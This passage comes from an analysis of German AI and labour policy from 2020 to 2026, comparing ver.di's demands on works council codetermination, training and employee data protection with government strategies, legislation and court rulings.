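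The government had not yet decided how to divide the extra €2 billion, and savings elsewhere would have to offset any further spending on the strategy fully and permanently. As in 2018, the government did not give a total for funding related to work and employees. It reaffirmed its goal of 100 new AI professorships and planned a network of at least twelve research centres and application hubs.

ver.di's demand for more research did better than most. The government announced funding for research on reliable AI and on methods of testing it, and research on work was already under way. Hoppe and Hermes (2021), in *Beschäftigteninteressen und Regulierungserfordernisse bei KI-Anwendungen*, examined what clerical employees expect of AI and which rules their councils could negotiate. Their study belonged to a project that the federal research ministry funded. Hermes worked for IG Metall, and Hoppe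 for INPUT Consulting, the firm that also published Schröder and Röspel's selection. Public money was therefore reaching researchers close to the unions, though on a much smaller scale than the spending on supercomputers.

### The open demands compared with the update

A search found no comment by ver.di on the update, and Schröder's scorecard appeared before the cabinet adopted the update. The table lists the six demands that he did not consider fully met, and its last column compares them with the text of the update. Neither Schröder nor ver.di made this comparison.

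| ver.di's demand | Schröder's rating of the study commission | What the update contains |
|---|---|---|
| State-funded part-time training | Unmet | Nothing |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Unmet | Nothing |
| Legal right to lifelong training | Partly met | More courses and guidance, but no individual right |
| Employee data protection act | Partly met | A commitment to examine the idea |
| Stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Partly met | A survey of changes needed in labour and social law, with no commitment on contributions |
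| Fair distribution of work | Partly met | Monitoring of AI's effects, with no measure on working hours |

The government had made the least progress on employee data protection, given how long it had been considering the matter. The governing parties agreed in 2018 to examine a separate act, and the AI strategy repeated this intention that November. Two years later, the government was still only promising to examine it.

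The government was willing to fund training courses, platforms and advice, but did not offer employees a right to time off to use them. In a year of lockdowns and short-time work, it was reluctant to create a new entitlement of unknown cost, although employees working fewer hours also had more time to learn.

The strategy's silence on whistleblowers is less significant than it seems, because a 2019 EU directive already required Germany to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law, with a deadline of December 2021. An AI strategy was not the obvious place to address the issue. The same defence partly applies to social insurance and working hours, which affect far more than AI. It is weaker for part-time training, because the government itself treated training as central to its response to AI.

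The update gave none of the six demands more than study or general support, so the 2018 strategy's lack of enforceable rights remained. The update added to the 2018 strategy without replacing it, so the earlier promises still stood. Several demands that Schröder had marked as met, such as research and early involvement, also appear in the update in some form.

### Bitkom's complaint

Bitkom responded on the day the cabinet adopted the update. Its president, Achim Berg, welcomed the signal that AI mattered but said the update lacked clear priorities. Bitkom (2020) also complained that the update's many projects had no clear targets, so nobody could later measure the strategy's success or correct its course. These objections had little to do with workers' rights. The association wanted another update in the next parliamentary term.

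The complaint is largely justified. The update ends with about six pages of further steps, most of which have no date or quantity. The government was collecting indicators such as companies' use of AI and the number of scientific publications, but without targets these only recorded what happened. It also did not say how many workers should receive AI training by 2025 or how many workplaces the future centres should reach, so a union could not have shown that the programmes had fallen short.

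However, Bitkom and the unions would have chosen different targets. Bitkom wanted to spread AI through companies and public administration and to build German "AI champions" that lead their markets. It opposed a separate law on AI and preferred to develop existing rules for high-risk uses. The DGB, by contrast, proposed a certification scheme and complaints bodies. If the government had followed Bitkom's advice and concentrated on a few priorities, the small programmes for participation at work might have been among the first to be cut.

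## From the works council law of 2021 to the AI plan of 2026

In May 2021, the Bundestag passed the Works Council Modernisation Act (*Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*), which fulfilled the government's 2018 promise to amend the Works Constitution Act. It took effect on 18 June 2021. Much of the act simplifies works council elections and protects employees from dismissal when they try to set up a council, and three of its provisions mention AI.

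The most useful of the 2021 act's AI provisions treats an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council no longer has to show that it needs outside help. Employer and council can also agree on a standing expert for AI. This goes further than the government's promise and comes fairly close to the permanent advice that ver.di wanted. But the two sides must still agree on who the expert is, what the expert examines and the fee. An employer can stall by disputing the daily rate, and the council then has to go to court, as before. The act also does not define AI, so the two sides can argue over whether a particular program counts.

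The other two provisions are the clarifications announced in 2018. Employers must inform the council in good time when they plan working procedures that include AI, and the council's right of consent to selection guidelines also applies when AI helps to draw them up. If a supermarket chain uses software to work out from past hires which applicants to invite, it needs the council's consent to the resulting criteria, just as it would if the personnel department had written them.

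Parliament gave councils less on training than ver.di had hoped for. If a council and an employer cannot agree on training measures, either side can now call the conciliation board, but the board may only mediate, and the employer can still refuse without consequence. The same act gave councils a full right of codetermination over how employees carry out mobile work, so the governing parties were willing to create a new binding right but chose not to create one for AI.

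### What ver.di found missing

ver.di considered the act insufficient because it gave works councils no binding right of codetermination over the whole process of introducing AI. In the call centre with the AI assistant, the council would now get its expert sooner, and the expert might well conclude that twelve calls an hour are too many. The council would still have no right to bargain over the number of agents.

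In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a group works council's request to stop the use of ChatGPT at a company until the company had negotiated with the council. The company had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT for work and issued guidelines on how to do so. Employees used it in a web browser, through accounts they had opened themselves. The court held that the guidelines concerned how employees do their work, which the employer can decide alone. The rule on monitoring devices did not require the company to negotiate either, because the company could not see what employees typed into their private accounts.

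The reasoning is sound if the rule is meant to prevent surveillance, but the result is odd. If the company had bought licences and logged their use, the council could have insisted on an agreement, although the effect on people's jobs would have been the same. Such cases matter more as the tools spread. In a guide for works and staff councils, Grasy, Seibold and Klengel (2024) observed that companies were increasingly using systems such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which fundamentally change familiar ways of working.

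The 2021 works council act did not cover staff councils in public authorities. Parliament rewrote the Federal Staff Representation Act in the same year but did not include a comparable rule on AI experts.

### The employers' case

The Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) has long wanted the law to move in the opposite direction. It objects to the courts' broad reading of the rule on monitoring devices and wants faster procedures.

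Giving works councils a right over the whole process of introducing AI would require many more negotiations. Suppose a company uses 30 programs with AI functions and each changes noticeably four times a year. If management and the council spend two hours on each change, they need 240 hours a year, or six working weeks, even if they always agree. If they disagree, a conciliation board can take months, and by then the supplier may have replaced the disputed version.

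Employers can also appeal to the division of responsibility in German company law. Owners bear the losses from a bad investment, so they decide whether to invest, while the works council protects employees from particular harms. Giving the council a binding say over whether and how a company introduces AI would blur this division, since AI is becoming part of ordinary software and is hard to separate from running the business.

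The argument about time is weaker than it looks, because a framework agreement can let harmless updates through and reserve talks for those that affect ratings, workloads or jobs. Industry itself recommends such agreements in some cases. Bitkom's guide *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026) covers the main points of a works agreement on AI and includes a chapter on when one is the right approach. The argument about responsibility is harder to answer, because it does not depend on how well the procedure works.

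Surveys of managers and works councils in 2024 and 2025 give some idea of how codetermination on AI works in practice. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, describes a split between workplaces where the two sides cooperate and those where they are in conflict. Three quarters of the managers and two thirds of the works councils saw productivity gains from AI, but only a minority of the establishments had used these gains to cut staff. Companies mainly used AI to improve quality, reduce errors and relieve overwork. Both groups reported that acceptance had grown between the two surveys.

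Employers can cite these findings as evidence that AI has so far done little harm under the existing law. Unions can reply that a stronger right would change little in cooperative workplaces but is needed in the others. The surveys cannot show which workplaces would cooperate if the law changed. Giving works councils a stronger legal position might make employers more willing to talk, or less willing to buy the software at all.

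### Time to train and employee data

State-funded part-time training came closest to becoming law in 2022 and 2023. The labour ministry drafted an "education time" (*Bildungszeit*) on the Austrian model, which would have let employees, with their employer's agreement, take up to a year off for training or train part-time for up to two years while the state replaced part of their pay. The FDP, then part of the governing coalition, resisted the plan, and the bill the cabinet approved in March 2023 no longer contained it.

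Parliament instead introduced a qualification allowance (*Qualifizierungsgeld*), available since April 2024. It replaces 60 per cent of the net pay that employees lose during training, or 67 per cent for those with children. The employer has to apply for it and pay for the course, which must last more than 120 hours. Companies qualify only if structural change threatens the jobs of at least a fifth of their workforce, or a tenth if they have fewer than 250 employees.

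The bank clerk who wants to cut her week from 38 hours to 25 benefits from the allowance only if her bank is retraining staff on this scale and has chosen her to take part. She cannot claim it herself. The allowance somewhat strengthens her works council, because the employer normally needs a works agreement or a collective agreement to qualify.

Austria's experience supports some of the doubts about ver.di's original idea. The Austrian government ended its scheme in spring 2025, citing its rising cost and poor targeting, and planned a stricter successor for 2026. A German version could have avoided some of these problems by setting conditions on the courses, but each condition would have made the entitlement less open to workers who want to choose what they learn.

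A general right to training did not follow either. Since 2021, employees without a vocational qualification who meet certain conditions have been legally entitled to support for obtaining one. This helps an unskilled warehouse worker, but not a bank clerk who is already qualified. In 2024 the OECD found that Germany still had difficulty promoting lifelong learning among some groups, which also hampers retraining for AI. It regarded the regional future centres as small initiatives that close local gaps. It saw the social partners' lack of AI expertise, and of the resources to acquire it, as their biggest challenge.

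The labour and interior ministries circulated a draft of the employee data protection act in October 2024, with rules on monitoring, profiling and the use of AI to assess employees. The draft would also have restricted the use of unlawfully processed employee data in court, a demand from the DGB's ten-point plan. The governing coalition collapsed on 6 November, before the cabinet had approved it. In their 2025 coalition agreement, the CDU/CSU and SPD called for fair rules on data in companies that use AI, but did not name a separate act. It is unclear whether the government returned to the act, or to part-time training, in 2026.

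### Demands met by other routes

One of ver.di's early demands did become law, through the European Union. Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI regulation has prohibited employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Mühlberg had called for such a ban in call centres in 2018.

In the example, the assistant may therefore no longer estimate whether an agent is irritated. It might still be allowed to estimate whether she is tired, because the regulation's definition of emotions excludes physical states such as fatigue. Unlike codetermination, the ban also protects employees in workplaces without a works council.

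Other demands had mixed results.

| ver.di's demand | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | A 2023 act protects people who report crimes and breaches of many listed rules |
| Duty to label chatbots | The EU's AI regulation requires providers to make clear that users are dealing with AI |
| Contributions from platform operators | A 2024 EU directive makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for national law |
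| More workplace inspections | From 2026, the Länder have to inspect at least 5 per cent of workplaces a year |
| Shorter working hours | No general reduction, and the 2025 coalition agreement envisages a weekly limit on hours in place of the daily one |

The AI strategy had little influence on the whistleblower act and the platform directive, since both stem from wider European legislation. The plan for a weekly limit on working hours is closer to what Bitkom wanted in 2018 than to ver.di's demand. Under the plan, an employer could ask for a longer shift on a busy day and a shorter one later, without reducing total hours.

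### The film agreement of February 2025

ver.di did not have to wait for parliament in every industry. In February 2025 it reached an agreement on generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or sound, with the producers' association Produktionsallianz. The actors' union BFFS negotiated alongside it. The agreement covers digital replicas of actors and rests on consent, pay and transparency. If a producer wants to generate a further scene from recordings of an actor, the actor has to know about it, agree to it and receive money for it.

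This gives actors a share of the income AI generates from their work, which ver.di had sought for all workers. It also comes at the right moment, before the replica exists. In the United States, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won comparable rules in 2023 after a 118-day strike.

However, actors are unusually well placed to bargain over AI. The law already protects a person's face and voice, so a producer who copies them without permission risks a lawsuit, and an agreement gives the producer legal certainty. A call centre agent's best answers may also train the software that replaces her, but they are not recognisably hers and are usually part of the employer's records. A replica clause also cannot help an actor who loses a part to an artificial figure that resembles no real person.

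Bargaining also depends on how well employees are organised. The film agreement and the earlier arrangements at Ergo and Deutsche Telekom all come from industries or companies with an established negotiating partner. Ernesto Klengel, who directs the Hugo Sinzheimer Institute for labour law at the Hans Böckler Foundation, sees a similar limit for works councils. He argued in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that they do their best to reduce the risks of AI for their colleagues, but that standards and rules above company level are indispensable in the medium term. One set of standards would spare thousands of councils from examining the same product separately.

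### The plan "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030"

The federal government presented its next large AI plan, "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", at the Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 and 3 November 2026. A task force under the digital ministry had begun work on the plan on 2 July. The plan has 18 key measures, according to *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (Hesse, 2026). They are meant to spread AI in business and administration, build computing infrastructure, secure access to the most advanced models, train and attract specialists, and strengthen safe use and participation in society. State secretaries from the ministries will meet at least quarterly to check progress.

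The government wrote that the next twelve to eighteen months would decide whether Germany could narrow the gap with the United States and China. The Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa, gives these targets for 2030:

- at least 80 per cent of large companies and 55 per cent of small and medium-sized ones use AI
- the number of AI start-ups triples
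- AI-based activity accounts for more than 10 per cent of economic output
- 90 per cent of federal agencies use at least one AI application for their core tasks.

Bitkom complained in 2020 that nobody could measure the success of the government's AI policy. These targets address that complaint, but they measure only how widely AI spreads or how much it produces, not whether employees had a say, received training or worked under less strain. A company that introduced AI against its works council's advice would count towards the 80 per cent just as much as one that followed all six of the DGB's steps.

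In the passage that dpa quoted, the government wants innovation to lead to growth, prosperity and security as well as "gesellschaftlichen Fortschritt, Teilhabe und demokratische Resilienz" (social progress, participation and democratic resilience). *Teilhabe* means that people share in the life and benefits of society. A government can promote it without extending *Mitbestimmung*, the legal term for a works council's say.

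The targets will affect employees in small companies and federal agencies, the two groups that codetermination over AI serves least well. Small companies often have no works council, so much of the growth towards 55 per cent will take place where nobody can demand an agreement. Federal agencies have staff councils, but these lack the access to experts that works councils gained in 2021. An AI application for core tasks might sort benefit claims or draft decisions, work that many ver.di members do. Menhard (2026) reported in *KI-Torschlusspanik* that AI as a driver of the economy was the dominant theme of the summit, and that public administration was a particularly attractive market. Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, likewise identified the plan's concerns as computing power, capable models and, above all, wide use.

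Chancellor Friedrich Merz took a different line at the summit, saying that AI was social policy and that people should be at the centre. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights organisation, welcomed his words in *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) but objected that critical voices and civil society were hardly represented at the summit. Two days later it criticised the plan itself in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), where Jasmin Ehbauer and Joris Leander Kanowski pointed out that only ministries had sat on the task force. In 2018 the government had at least invited associations and social partners to comment on its key points.

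Ehbauer and Kanowski recognised many of the measures from earlier coalition agreements and digital strategies, and thought that the new ones still lacked money or legal substance. Society was the official framework, they wrote, but the measures clearly focused on industrial policy and hardly addressed society. They were most puzzled that the ministries had barely explained what role European laws such as the AI regulation should play. This omission matters for employees because the ban on reading their emotions came from that regulation.

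The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described the German debate as a contest between a "Team Yes" and a "Team No". According to Ehbauer and Kanowski, Team Yes wants to accelerate now so that Germany has the chance to deal with everything else later. ver.di fits neither team because it wants companies to use AI but also wants to settle working conditions before an AI system is introduced. Good work by design was meant to prevent those conditions from being left until later.

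### Clear rules, European clouds and ten theses

ver.di's chair, Frank Werneke, spoke to the Funke newspapers on the first day of the summit. Marks (2026), in *„KI verändert die Arbeitswelt rasant“*, reported that Werneke expected AI to change almost every job and called for clear rules. He also wanted Europe to become less dependent on American and Chinese manufacturers, and specifically asked for European cloud services to which neither government has access.

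The government and ver.di are close on this last point. In the plan, the government also seeks "sovereign" models from Europe and its partners, although Ehbauer and Kanowski suspected that the ministries still firmly counted on American suppliers for the best models. European suppliers would be easier to hold to European law, and public authorities could better protect citizens' data. But using European suppliers would not by itself improve working conditions, because an employer could just as easily use a German-made assistant to raise the target to twelve calls an hour.

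On 10 November ver.di published a position paper with the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering (IAO), a research institute that advises companies on how to organise work. Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026) describes it as ten guiding theses on how companies can use the potential of AI while securing good working conditions. The subtitle links employee participation to stronger innovation.

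Working with this partner gives ver.di a better chance of reaching managers who would ignore a union leaflet. It also favours the argument that participation benefits companies, which employers can accept without conceding a right. Like the union's 2020 ethical guidelines, the theses are not binding by themselves.

### The DGB and the employers

The DGB pressed for binding rights in 2026. In February, it called for new, clear rules on codetermination, among other things, while acknowledging that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees were rare (*KI in der Arbeitswelt*, 2026). A motion to its congress in May proposed that major decisions, including changes to the organisation of work, should by law require the supervisory board's consent (DGB, 2026). The chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, would lose the second vote that breaks ties on these decisions, and an impartial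 procedure would replace it. The shareholders' side could then no longer use that vote to push through a far-reaching AI programme, but employee representatives could not block one on their own either. The change would apply only to companies large enough to have such a board.

The DGB and the BDA also tried to write a joint paper on AI. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported in December that they agreed on the opportunities AI offers the economy, but not on the role of codetermination. The DGB, not ver.di, negotiated the paper, but codetermination was also the point on which ver.di had found the 2021 act insufficient.

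A joint proposal from unions and employers would have been hard for the government to refuse, because neither governing party would have had to overrule its traditional allies. Without one, any new right for works councils depends on a compromise between the SPD, which is closer to the unions on this question, and the CDU/CSU, which is closer to the employers.
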